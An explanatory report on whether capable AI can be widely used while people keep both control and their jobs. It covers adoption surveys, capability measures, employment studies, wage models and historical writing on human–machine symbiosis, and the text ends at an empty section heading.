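# Keeping human control and human jobs while capable AI is widely used

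## What would it mean to use AI everywhere and keep both control and jobs?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things that used to take human thought, such as reading a document, writing a program or estimating the cost of a repair. Much of the recent interest is in AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little human direction. Most people would accept each of three aims on its own: people should be able to use AI wherever it is useful, stay in charge of what it does, and keep their work. It is much less clear that anyone can have all three at once. This doubt is stronger with agents than it was with earlier office software, because an agent can finish a piece of work and not just help with it.

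A hypothetical insurance claims office shows the difficulty. Its sixty handlers each settle twenty home and motor claims a day, for a total of 1,200. The insurer then buys AI agents that can read a claim, compare it with the policy, estimate the repair bill, and pay or refuse the claim.

If the insurer wants wide use and firm control, it can let the AI agents settle every claim and keep five experienced people to write the rules, review a daily sample and stop the system when something looks wrong. That might give it very good control, but fifty-five people would lose their jobs.

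Perhaps the insurer keeps all sixty handlers and still runs every claim through the agents. To pay the handlers, it uses the cheap processing to take on ten times the business, and each handler now approves 200 decisions a day. In an eight-hour day that leaves 2.4 minutes per claim, which is hardly enough to read the file, let alone disagree with the agent, so the handlers keep their jobs but their control is mostly a formality.

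A regulator who disliked this could require a handler to review each file and decide before seeing the agent's answer. The office would again have work for sixty people, and a person would decide every refusal. But the agents would then provide only an expensive second opinion, and a competitor under looser rules could charge lower premiums.

The three aims may still be compatible. Handlers might use the hours they save to visit flooded houses, which software cannot do and customers may well value. A good checking tool might cut the time a person needs to verify a piece of work from twenty minutes to two. How much the aims conflict depends on facts such as how much more of a service people buy when it gets cheaper, and how much quicker it is to check a piece of work than to do it. Those facts differ from trade to trade and change as the agents improve.

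### How far wide use has come

Wide use is the easiest of the aims to measure. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, a running survey of US employees, found that in August 2026, 53% used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% every day. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that 21% used it at least occasionally when Gallup began asking in 2023. In August, 49% of employees said their organisation had brought in AI tools. That is a share of employees, not firms, so large employers count for more than small ones.

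AI is still far from being used everywhere. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) drew on a summer 2026 survey of 38,375 US adults and found that 55% of workers do not use AI for their work even once a month. (Gallup reports a higher share of users, partly because it counts people who use AI only a few times a year.) The benefits are more concentrated than the use. Only 9% of workers said that AI saves them eight or more hours a week, yet they account for more than half of all the hours saved. Use also varies by industry. Gallup puts daily use at 44% of employees in technology and 29% in finance, but only 8% to 17% in seven other industries. Where employers have adopted AI, 65% of employees see a positive effect on their productivity but just 14% strongly agree that it has transformed how work gets done, so for most of them AI is still a faster way to do familiar work.

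AI's capabilities have grown faster than offices' use of them. The usual measure of these capabilities comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives AI models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and rates each task by how long it took a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured the horizon on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They put it at up to 27 hours for publicly available models in November 2026 and found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

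The 27 hours measure the difficulty of the task, not how long the model can run unattended, and a 50% success rate would be poor for an office that pays out other people's money. The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take a person two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take thirty, but that difficulty climbs steadily after that. So the step from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold gain. If anything, this makes the recent doublings more impressive than the early ones.

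The more serious limit is that developers can train a model hard on work that a computer can mark automatically, like code and mathematics, but much less easily on work whose quality is a matter of opinion or takes months to show. METR's update included some tasks of the second kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations and judged none of the results useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the two strongest, on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. In the claims office, an agent with this profile could probably settle a claim for a cracked windscreen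 today, but probably not one for a fire that the handler suspects the owner of starting.

### Control over a decision, a firm and a country

"Keeping control" can refer to quite different things, and people who disagree about whether it is happening are often looking at different levels.

The narrowest kind of control is over a single AI decision. Human oversight is the ability to understand, check, correct or stop what an AI system does. If an AI agent refuses an insurance claim for a burst pipe, for example, someone should be able to find out why, check the reasons against the policy, and reverse the refusal or stop it from going out. That person needs time, information, and the authority to overrule the system without having to justify each case to a manager who is keeping count.

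Another kind of control is control over an organisation that runs on AI. The insurer's directors need to be able to decide how strict the office should be, change the system or its supplier, and keep operating if they switch the system off. Oversight of single decisions does not guarantee any of this. Handlers might be free to overturn each refusal that reaches them while the overall refusal rate rises gradually every year because of a setting that nobody chose. Or the last person who knew how to settle a claim by hand may have retired, so the directors can turn the agents off only by closing the business. Conversely, a board can firmly control its company even though no human looks at ordinary claims.

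Control over the economy and the state is broader still. Voters, courts, regulators and customers set the terms on which insurers operate. Governments and firms listen to them partly because they have leverage, the ability to withhold something the other party needs or to penalize it. Workers can strike, for example, and taxpayers fund the state. If firms and governments come to need people less, that leverage may shrink even if every company has perfect control of its own AI. This slow loss of human influence is called gradual disempowerment, and it can happen without any single decision or company going wrong.

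At every level, one should also ask which humans are in control. Molesworth, Grigore and colleagues (2025), in *Metaphors of symbiosis*, studied how fifteen science fiction films imagine people and AI together. In one of the films, *Moon*, a mining company's robot has to serve either the company's output or the only worker on the site. Both options serve human goals. An AI claims agent that follows the directors' instructions to refuse as many claims as the law permits is also under human control, but that control does not help the family with the burst pipe.

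### A job, employment or an income

The aim of keeping people's work has the same problem. Suppose one of the sixty handlers has done the job for twenty years. A contract clause that forbids the insurer to replace staff with software protects that particular job. This is a form of employment protection, the laws and contract terms that limit when and how an employer may replace, dismiss or discipline workers. Retraining, or a subsidy to firms that hire, protects employment in general, so the handler will have paid work, though perhaps outside insurance or for less money. A pension or a monthly payment from the state protects income, even if the handler never works again.

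A measure can succeed on one of these counts and fail on the others. The clause might save all sixty posts while the insurer stops recruiting, leaving a school-leaver who would have joined the office next year without that job. A generous payment could keep every household solvent in a town with no jobs. Whether that counts as success depends on what work was for. The payment replaces a job that was only a source of money, but it replaces only part of one that also provided skill, standing and the leverage that comes from being needed. Reports on whether people have lost jobs to AI so far often mix up the three counts, since a worker who moves to worse-paid employment has lost a job without adding to unemployment.

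### Who gains from whom

Several writers have borrowed from biology to describe the relationship people and AI would have if people got what they want. Biologists sort lasting relationships between species by whether each species gains, loses or is unaffected.

| Relationship | Sign for each party | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mutualism | plus / plus | A clownfish drives off the fish that eat its sea anemone, and the anemone's stinging tentacles protect the clownfish |
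| Commensalism | plus / zero | Cattle egrets catch the insects that grazing cattle stir up, and the cattle are typically unaffected |
| Parasitism | plus / minus | A parasitic worm lives inside its host at the host's expense |

*Modeling symbiosis by interactions through species carrying capacities* (Yukalov, Yukalova and Sornette, 2010), the source of these examples, also expresses the classification mathematically. A species' carrying capacity is the largest population that its surroundings can sustain indefinitely. Most simple models treat this as a fixed number, but the paper splits it into a natural part, which the environment supplies, and a part that depends on the other species. For each species, an interaction coefficient sets the size and direction of that second part. The coefficient is positive if the other species raises the carrying capacity and negative if it lowers it. In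 mutualism, both coefficients are positive. In commensalism, one is positive and the other is zero. For example, more cattle raise the number of egrets that a field can feed, but the number of egrets doesn't affect the number of cattle.

The natural part is always above zero in the model, so each species could live without the other. It can serve as a no-interaction baseline, meaning how well off a party would be if the other did not exist, and the signs indicate departures from it. Yukalov and colleagues also intend the model for economies, including relations between firms and banks, so applying the scheme to people and AI is a modest step. However, population size is a poor measure of human welfare, because a society can grow while its members become worse off.

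A more basic limitation is that the signs describe an outcome but not its causes. The model's user chooses the coefficients, and the equations then determine whether the populations settle down, explode or die out. The equations don't explain why a coefficient is zero or what might change it next year. Yukalov and colleagues mention lone jackals in India that trail a tiger at a safe distance and feed on its kills, which the tiger tolerates. This relationship has the same plus and zero as that of the egrets and the cattle. But the jackal's position, unlike the egret's, seems to depend on the tolerance of an animal that could kill it. If people one day benefited from AI while the AI neither gained nor lost, the relationship would fit the label "commensalism", but the label wouldn't show whether people depended on the AI's tolerance in the same way.

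Molesworth and colleagues treat commensalism, in which one side benefits and the other is unharmed, as a form of mutualism. Keeping the two apart is more useful here, because a party that gains from a relationship has a reason to maintain it and a party that gets nothing does not. Molesworth and colleagues also make a distinction that the signs don't show, between obligate relationships, in which one party cannot survive without the other, and facultative ones, in which each could manage alone. In *WALL-E*, another film they discuss, the humans have stopped working and could not do without the machines that look after them, but the machines could carry on alone.

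### Butler and Licklider

That asymmetry worried people long before there were computers. In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter by the English writer Samuel Butler titled *Darwin Among the Machines*. *Darwin Among the Machines* predicted that mankind would be succeeded as the dominant form of life by machines, which people were improving far faster than nature improves animals. People would then be to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and they might be better off for it. Butler thought it reasonable to suppose that "the machines will treat us kindly", because they would depend on people to build, feed and repair them, much as people depend on livestock.

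In the terms above this is mutualism, and the benefit to humans depends on the machines' need for human labour. Butler saw that this need would last only until machines could reproduce without help, which seemed remote in 1863. A present-day version of the same condition is AI independence, the share of its output that an AI population could still produce without human labour, institutions and infrastructure. As that share rises, Butler's reason for expecting machines to treat people kindly gets weaker. Even while the dependence lasts, the letter describes a future in which people have any amount of work, tending the machines as "patient slaves", but control nothing. Butler disliked this future, or pretended to, and the letter ends by calling for the destruction of every machine.

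Nearly a century later, the American psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, described an arrangement much closer to combining all three aims. People and computers would work together as closely as the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree cannot reproduce without the insect, and the insect's larva feeds inside the tree. People would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work in between. When Licklider recorded his own working hours in 1957, he found that about 85% of what he considered thinking time went on routine preparation: looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs.

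The comparison with the fig tree is loose, because the insect gets a meal and Licklider named nothing that the computer would get. The partnership he described is closer to commensalism, in which only one side benefits, than to mutualism, though he did not call it commensalism. He also did not expect the partnership to last. People would set the goals "at least in the early years", and he was willing to concede that machines alone would eventually dominate in thinking. A study group for the US Air Force had guessed that by 1980 machines would be able to do much militarily significant thinking alone. Licklider reckoned that this left about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen might turn out to be ten or five hundred.

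Licklider contrasted this partnership with some large computer systems of the 1950s, whose engineers had tried to automate everything and fallen short. The human operators were there mainly to do the tasks that could not feasibly be automated, "more to help than to be helped", as he put it. The handler with 200 approvals to get through in a day is in a similar position.

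## What has AI done to jobs so far?

AI has probably made it harder for young people to get started in some office occupations, but there is little sign that it has reduced overall employment. US unemployment was 4.1% in October 2026 and has stayed below 5% since September 2021, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Some widely quoted figures that look much more alarming come from employers' own accounts of their job cuts.

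### Job cuts that employers blame on AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a US firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that employers announce each month by the reason given. Employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts from January to November 2026, or 21% of the total, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025 (Giella, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, 2026).

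AI's share of announced job cuts rose partly because employers announced far fewer cuts of other kinds. The number of AI cuts grew 2.6-fold, but their share more than quadrupled, from just under 5%. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, puts all cuts at 692,510, down 41%, with government cuts down 92%. If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, AI's share would be about 12%. The monthly count of AI cuts also varies widely. It was only about 1,200 in October and about 21,000 in November, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, and 38,579 in May, according to CME Group (2026). A few large companies can evidently raise or lower the monthly count sharply.

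An announced cut is a plan that may take years to carry out. In November Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. A company can do much of that over four years by not replacing people who retire. Employers also choose which reason to give for a cut. A firm with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that it is automating, and a firm that cuts staff to pay for its AI spending may name AI even though no software has taken over the work. All of this would make the count too high. Since 2025, New York has asked employers to disclose on layoff notices whether AI played a part. Giella reports that no employer filed a notice citing AI in the year after the change. Either employers exaggerate AI's role in their announcements or they don't disclose it on official forms.

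The count can also be too low. If the claims office uses its agents to handle the growth in business instead of hiring ten more people, it has no job cuts to announce. If a company drops its translation agency because software now does the translating, the agency will probably attribute its own layoffs to losing a customer.

SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a survey of 1,250 US workers, commissioned by the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon, in which about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. Roughly 160 million people are employed in the US, so 3% would be nearly five million, more than twenty times the 208,000 job cuts attributed to AI that the bank Goldman Sachs counts since May 2023. But the 3% amounts to about forty respondents, and dismissed workers often cannot know the real reason they lost their jobs. In the same survey, about 6% said they had found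 a job that did not exist before AI, and about 9% reported a promotion they connected with AI.

Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* that Goldman Sachs sets its figure of 208,000 job cuts against 319,000 new jobs building data centres. The new jobs outnumber the cuts, but few laid-off marketing assistants will move into construction, and the building jobs will last only until the data centres are finished.

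### Young workers on American payrolls

Payroll records show who is employed, regardless of what employers say. The best-known study of these records is *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), updated in August 2026 with data through June. It uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms. It ranks occupations by AI exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work language models could do, and divides the ranking into fifths.

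Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI fell about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the other three fifths it grew about 10%. For every 100 young workers in each group at the start, there are now 89 in the more exposed occupations and 110 in the less exposed ones. The study's headline figure is 19%, because 89 is 19% less than 110. It does not mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. This gap was 15% in July 2025. More experienced workers show no comparable gap, and employment in the sample as a whole rose about 6%.

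The argument for blaming AI depends heavily on the comparison with those older colleagues, because a cause such as high interest rates hurting banks would probably affect 45-year-olds in exposed bank jobs too. The gap remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out technology firms and computer occupations, and when they adjusted for interest rates and remote work. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, mainly to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where people use it mainly as an aid. The declines were also steepest in the states where use of Claude is highest.

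Young workers' employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, but adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces this to about 9 points. It is hard to say which estimate is better. The adjustment removes part of AI's own effect if AI is good at exactly the textbook knowledge that new graduates bring. But if the pandemic damaged young graduates' education, the unadjusted estimate includes the effect of that damage as well as AI's.

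The pandemic also makes the decline harder to interpret. Exposed occupations boomed relative to others until mid-2020 and have since fallen by about 30 points, of which about 13 reversed the boom. The other 17 took them below their relative level in 2018 and 2019, and the decline continued for more than three years after the boom had been reversed, which is hard to explain as a return to normal.

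National surveys show a smaller gap. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the gap for the youngest workers between 2022 and 2024 was about 2 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with 13 points in the ADP records. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services (21 and 23 points) and differ mainly on education, health and public administration. The finding therefore looks fairly well supported for white-collar industries but poorly supported for young Americans in general. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim to have isolated AI's effect.

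### Danish workplaces with and without chatbots

An occupation can be highly exposed to AI at a firm where nobody uses it. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, got round this by asking. With Statistics Denmark they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, all in eleven highly exposed occupations, and linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours through December 2024. They then applied a method called difference-in-differences, which in its simplest form is:

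*effect = (change among adopters since November 2022) − (change among non-adopters over the same period)*

The subtraction removes any fixed difference between the groups, along with anything that affected both alike. This matters because chatbot users whose employers encouraged them to use the tools earned about 9% more than comparable non-users, and that whole difference predates ChatGPT. Without the subtraction, it could be mistaken for an effect of using AI.

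Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours, and their estimates rule out average changes larger than 2%. The earnings result held even for people who used chatbots every day or said they saved more than an hour a day. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not grow or shrink relative to others.

Early-career employment fell in several Danish occupations exposed to AI, much as in the US, but it fell no more at workplaces that had taken up chatbots than at others. Humlum and Vestergaard's estimates rule out adoption having lowered the early-career share of staff by more than about a third of a percentage point at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. About 43% of workplaces did so, which means adoption could explain at most 0.14 points of a total fall of about 0.6 points.

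Both studies could be right, because they make different comparisons. Suppose one claims office has adopted AI and another only expects to, and both cut their yearly intake of trainees from ten to eight. The Danish method compares the two offices and finds no difference. The American method compares claims handling with an occupation such as plumbing, where hiring is unchanged, and finds a fall of 20%. The Danish method misses the effect of AI if both offices cut back because of it, while the American method wrongly attributes the fall to AI if the real cause was a run of storms that reduced the industry's profits. Humlum and Vestergaard mention hiring freezes in anticipation of AI as a possible cause of the Danish decline. The Danish records also end eighteen months before the American ones, at a time when most people were using chatbots rather than agents.

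Other studies from 2026 are just as divided. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a monthly US household survey and found that unemployment among new graduates did not rise significantly in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. This held even when they added people who want a job but don't count as unemployed. The result is compatible with the payroll study, because a graduate who hoped to be an analyst but works in a café still counts as employed. The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, also found no clear link between AI use and employment in October, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

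By contrast, *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US which finds that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the growth in those jobs from 2005 to 2019 would predict. The estimate depends on the assumption that the earlier trend would have continued, and the researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes other than AI.

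### Testing AI on paid projects

Researchers can test AI directly on paid work without waiting for job statistics. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do. Evaluators compare each result with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for the next best models in its table.

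Such a rise can turn an agent from a waste of time into a saving. Suppose a project takes a professional ten hours, checking an agent's attempt takes one hour, and the professional redoes every failure from scratch. Without AI, a hundred projects take 1,000 hours. With an agent that succeeds 2.5% of the time, they take 1,075 hours, 100 for checking and 975 for redoing failures. At a 41.3% success rate, they take 687 hours, 100 for checking and 587 for redoing, which saves almost a third. The agent saves time only if its success rate exceeds the ratio of checking time to working time, here one in ten, so even large improvements below that point give an employer no reason to start using it.

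Completing a freelance project is different from doing a whole job, because the project arrives with a brief that somebody has already written. Most jobs also involve finding out what the customer needs, noticing when a request makes no sense, and answering for the result if it goes wrong a month later. If each of the sixty claims handlers spends five hours of an eight-hour day on work that an agent could do, that adds up to the working time of about 37 people, but there may be no handler whose whole job the agent could take. We can't predict from a test score whether the insurer would dismiss 37 people and rearrange the rest of the work, or keep everyone and find other uses for the time.

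The score is a better guide for freelancers, who are paid by the project. A designer whose clients switch to an AI agent loses income immediately, but she won't appear in any count of layoffs because nobody has dismissed her.

### Dismissals, hiring, tasks and pay

Layoffs are the most visible kind of harm but so far one of the least common. In the ADP records, the rate at which young workers leave their employers has fallen since 2022, at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California. Losing a job can also do lasting damage. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that Goldman Sachs found displaced workers are taking about five weeks longer to find another job, and that workers aged 35 and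 over fare worst. Older workers therefore seem less at risk from AI than younger ones while they are employed, but worse off if they lose their jobs.

Slower hiring accounts for most of the gap among young workers. It harms people who don't get hired, and employment protection does little for them. It may also leave employers short of experienced staff later. According to the report that Irwin and Brown describe, the entry-level share of job advertisements in industries that use AI widely was 3% to 8% lower in the year to June 2026 than its average since 2021, while the share barely changed in the economy as a whole.

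Most people who use AI at work have seen the content of their jobs change. In Denmark, 85% of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. At workplaces that actively promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on entirely new tasks, such as reviewing AI output or writing rules for its use, compared with 8% elsewhere. This probably explains much of why hours and headcounts in Denmark have not changed.

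Pay has hardly changed either. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base salaries have followed much the same trend in occupations more and less exposed to AI. However, their records leave out bonuses, commissions and shares, which are largest in the well-paid office jobs that AI affects most. Pay may also be slow to adjust. In Denmark, 97.7% of chatbot users said AI had not affected their earnings. The exceptions are users who moved to a new occupation, whose earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. It isn't clear how much AI contributed to that, since people often change occupation for better pay.

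### How far the evidence carries over to stronger AI

Most of these records cover periods when AI systems were weaker than the ones now on sale. The Danish data end in December 2024, a few months before the best AI models reached a time horizon of about an hour, and the American payroll data end in June 2026, five months before publicly available models reached 27 hours. Employment has also responded far more slowly than capability has grown. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose about sixteenfold in thirteen months, while the gap for young American workers widened from 15% to 19% in eleven months. The existing data fit two explanations. Employers may need a few years to reorganise around a new tool, in which case much of the effect is still to come, or the tests may measure something that matters less to employers than it seems to.

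Goldman economist Joseph Briggs found that companies have historically waited for downturns to lay off workers whom automation could replace (Lichtenberg, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, 2026). The US has not had a recession since ChatGPT came out, so a calm labour market is less reassuring than it appears. Firms that could already manage with fewer people may not cut jobs until the next downturn.

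The method used in the payroll study and the Danish study also becomes less reliable as AI improves. Both estimate AI's effect by comparing people it affects a lot with people it affects less. If AI became capable of nearly every job, employment could fall in both groups together, and the measured difference would shrink towards zero just when the effect was largest. Economists would then have to rely on economy-wide figures such as employment and wages, which also change for many other reasons.

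An early sign that AI's effect on jobs is broadening would be the employment gap spreading to older workers, and there are hints of this among people aged 26 to 30. In the firms that Brynjolfsson and colleagues have followed since 2021, employment of this age group in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen about 7 points behind employment in the least exposed. In the firms followed since 2018, the gap is about 5 points, which is still small enough to be chance.

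## Would human work still pay if AI could do every task?

No economy has yet had AI that is better than people at every task, so economists rely on models and historical comparisons. In most of the models, people could still find paid work. Economists disagree about how much it would pay, which depends heavily on the price of computing.

### Comparative advantage

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) accepts that AI may one day outperform people at everything, but argues that most people might still have well-paid jobs. His argument rests on comparative advantage. A party has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less of other output to do it than anyone else would, even if another party is better at every task. For example, an investor who types faster than his secretary still pays the secretary to type, because typing would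 take time away from his deals.

Just as the investor has limited hours, AI has limited computing power, because every copy of a model needs some and the world has a finite amount at any moment. Smith imagines an amount of computing power that could produce $1,000 of value in an hour if used for medicine, or $2,000 if used for electrical engineering. A human doctor produces $200 in the same hour. If the AI sees the patient and the doctor stays at home, the total is $1,000. If the doctor sees the patient and the AI does the engineering, the total is $2,200, even though the AI would produce five times as much as the doctor in medicine.

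Some readers objected that computing will become too cheap for anyone to economise on it. Smith answered that cheaper AI makes society richer, and a richer society spends more on whatever AI does best, which keeps AI too valuable to use on tasks where it is less productive. When he republished the essay in 2026, he stressed that he was describing a possible future, not promising one.

### The ceiling that computing puts on wages

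Smith's example shows who should see the patient, but not what the doctor earns. The wage is easier to work out in an imaginary economy with two products, code and care.

| | Units of code | or units of care |
|---|---|---|
| One hour of computing | 100 | 20 |
| One human hour | 1 | 4 |

Suppose AI can write 100 units of code or provide 20 units of care in an hour of computing, while a person can write one unit of code or provide four units of care in an hour. AI is better at both, but it gives up five units of code for each unit of care, and a person gives up only a quarter of a unit, so people should specialise in care. If a hundred people each provide an hour of care, they free up 20 hours of computing, enough to write 2,000 units of code. In the same time, they could have written only 100 units themselves.

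An hour of human care yields 4 units, which AI could produce in 0.2 hours. No client will pay a carer more than it costs to rent that much computing, so:

*highest wage = computing hours that one human hour replaces × price of an hour of computing*

If computing costs $50 an hour, the wage cannot exceed $10, and if the price falls to $5, the most it can be is $1. People have the same comparative advantage in care at both prices, but this secures them a task and not a living wage. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* objects more generally that people could keep an advantage in a handful of leftover tasks at a fraction of today's pay.

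A wage of $1 an hour would be less alarming if everything else got cheaper too. When the price of computing falls from $50 to $5 an hour, a carer's hourly wage falls from $10 to $1, but the price of a unit of code also falls, from 50 cents to 5 cents, so an hour of care still buys 20 units. But the prices of some goods, such as land and energy, don't fall along with the price of computing, so a carer earning $1 an hour might be able to afford plenty of software but not a flat.

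People may be less likely to keep even this task than the arithmetic suggests. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, argues that the theory relies on simplifying assumptions that break down when AI is strong. One of these may be the assumption that employing people involves no overhead. In a debate on the blog Second Thoughts about this overhead and the lower quality of human work, one contributor replies that people would also be much cheaper. A low wage can make up for lower quality, but it doesn't remove the overhead. If it took 0.05 hours of computing to brief and check a carer for each hour worked, the wage ceiling would fall from $10 to $7.50. If it took 0.2 hours, nobody would take on a carer even for free.

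### When AI and people need the same resources

Comparative advantage protects people only if AI is limited by something they can live without, such as computing. People need energy, food and somewhere to live, so Smith makes an exception to his own argument. If AI's owners could turn any amount of energy and land into more computing, they might bid up prices until ordinary people could not afford fuel or food. He mentions two milder precedents. Agribusiness uses most of the Colorado River's water, sometimes leaving nearby households short, and historians think that growing crops for export worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s.

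Smith doubts that this will happen with AI, partly because he expects governments to limit or tax AI's use of resources before people starve. He also points out that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years while energy prices have changed little, so something other than energy must be limiting the supply of computing. The rising cost of factories is weak evidence for this, because newer factories also produce much more computing power. In 2026 he supported laws to keep data centres from taking too much of the energy and land that people need, so his optimism now depends partly on politics.

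### Wages just before full automation

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) formally models the approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people can. It divides work into tiny, unchanging tasks, such as recalling a theory or reading the expression on a student's face, and ranks them by complexity, meaning how much computing a machine needs to do them. In the model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, which rises over time, and only people can do the tasks above it. The tasks complement each other, so a large supply of some is of little use without the rest.

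In this model automation affects wages in two opposing ways. It raises output, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, but it also crowds workers into fewer tasks. The first effect is stronger early on and the second is stronger later. For a fixed amount of capital (*K*) and labour (*L*), workers stop being scarcer than machines when:

*share of tasks automated = (K/L) / (1 + K/L)*

With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, that happens when machines can do ten elevenths of tasks, or about 91%. In Korinek and Suh's illustration of this case, wages rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks, then drop by about 85%. So wages can collapse while some work still requires people. But they don't fall to zero. In the model, the wage after the collapse equals the wage with no automation, so workers lose everything they had gained from automation.

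Investment can delay or prevent a fall in wages, because new machines increase the demand for the tasks that only people can do. With the paper's illustrative numbers, wages grow fastest in the long run if machines take over about 9% of the remaining human tasks each year, and collapse if the rate stays above 18%. Wages can keep growing only if there is an endless supply of harder tasks. If there is a hardest task that people can do, wages collapse by the time machines reach it, no matter how much people save. If full automation takes five years in the model, wages collapse after about three. If a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks, wages collapse but start to recover around the ninth year.

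Smith reads the model as support for his view that people will lose the premium they earn for their skills but never become obsolete. That is a fair reading of the basic version, but Korinek and Suh also add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, that earns 10% of income. In that version, even under their mildest scenario, wages peak after about ten years and labour stops being scarce after about 25. Automating research can lift wages again.

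### Bottleneck tasks

Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) reaches similar conclusions with a different argument. It assumes that AI can do any work with a finite amount of computing, that the supply of computing grows without limit, that markets are competitive, and that doubling all inputs doubles output. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work from supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, must expand or become ever more expensive if the economy is to keep growing. The economy can grow without more supplementary work, such as hospitality and crafts.

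Restrepo proves that AI eventually does some of every kind of bottleneck work, even kinds that comparative advantage would seem to leave to people. If AI wrote all the code and people provided all the care, growth in computing would add more code but no more care. If care is a bottleneck, it then becomes valuable enough that some computing is used for it. Carers work alongside AI and earn exactly the ceiling, $10 in the example. If care is supplementary, AI may never take it over, but then carers earn less than the ceiling, because a higher wage would make it worthwhile to automate their work.

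Restrepo differs most from Smith over the price of computing. Smith expects the value of AI's time to rise without limit as society gets richer. In Restrepo's basic model it settles at a constant level, because once computing can do everything essential, each extra unit adds the same amount of output. Wages therefore level off while the economy keeps growing, and labour's share of income approaches zero. If AI also does scientific research, better technology makes computing more productive. Restrepo's equations then imply that wages keep growing, though more slowly than output.

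Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AGI. If they earned less, some of them could withdraw to a zone without AI, work as they used to, and produce more than they were earning outside. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, are less confident that workers would gain. Restrepo's proof starts from an economy with no automation, but today's economy is already partly automated. This matters because, in Korinek and Suh's model, a wage can end up no lower than it was without machines and still be far below its peak. The zone would also need land and materials, and Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails if AI competes for them.

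Two papers are more encouraging about the near term. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that labour's share of income in the US and eleven other industrialised countries is above the level that would maximise wages, so further automation should raise pay even as that share falls. They attribute 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to a falling labour share. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) presents a model in which AI lowers wages only if it can replace labour more easily than existing estimates suggest, but reduces labour's share much sooner. These estimates come from economies in which production still needs human workers, so they are a better guide to the next stage of automation than to a time when AI could do every task.

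### New tasks

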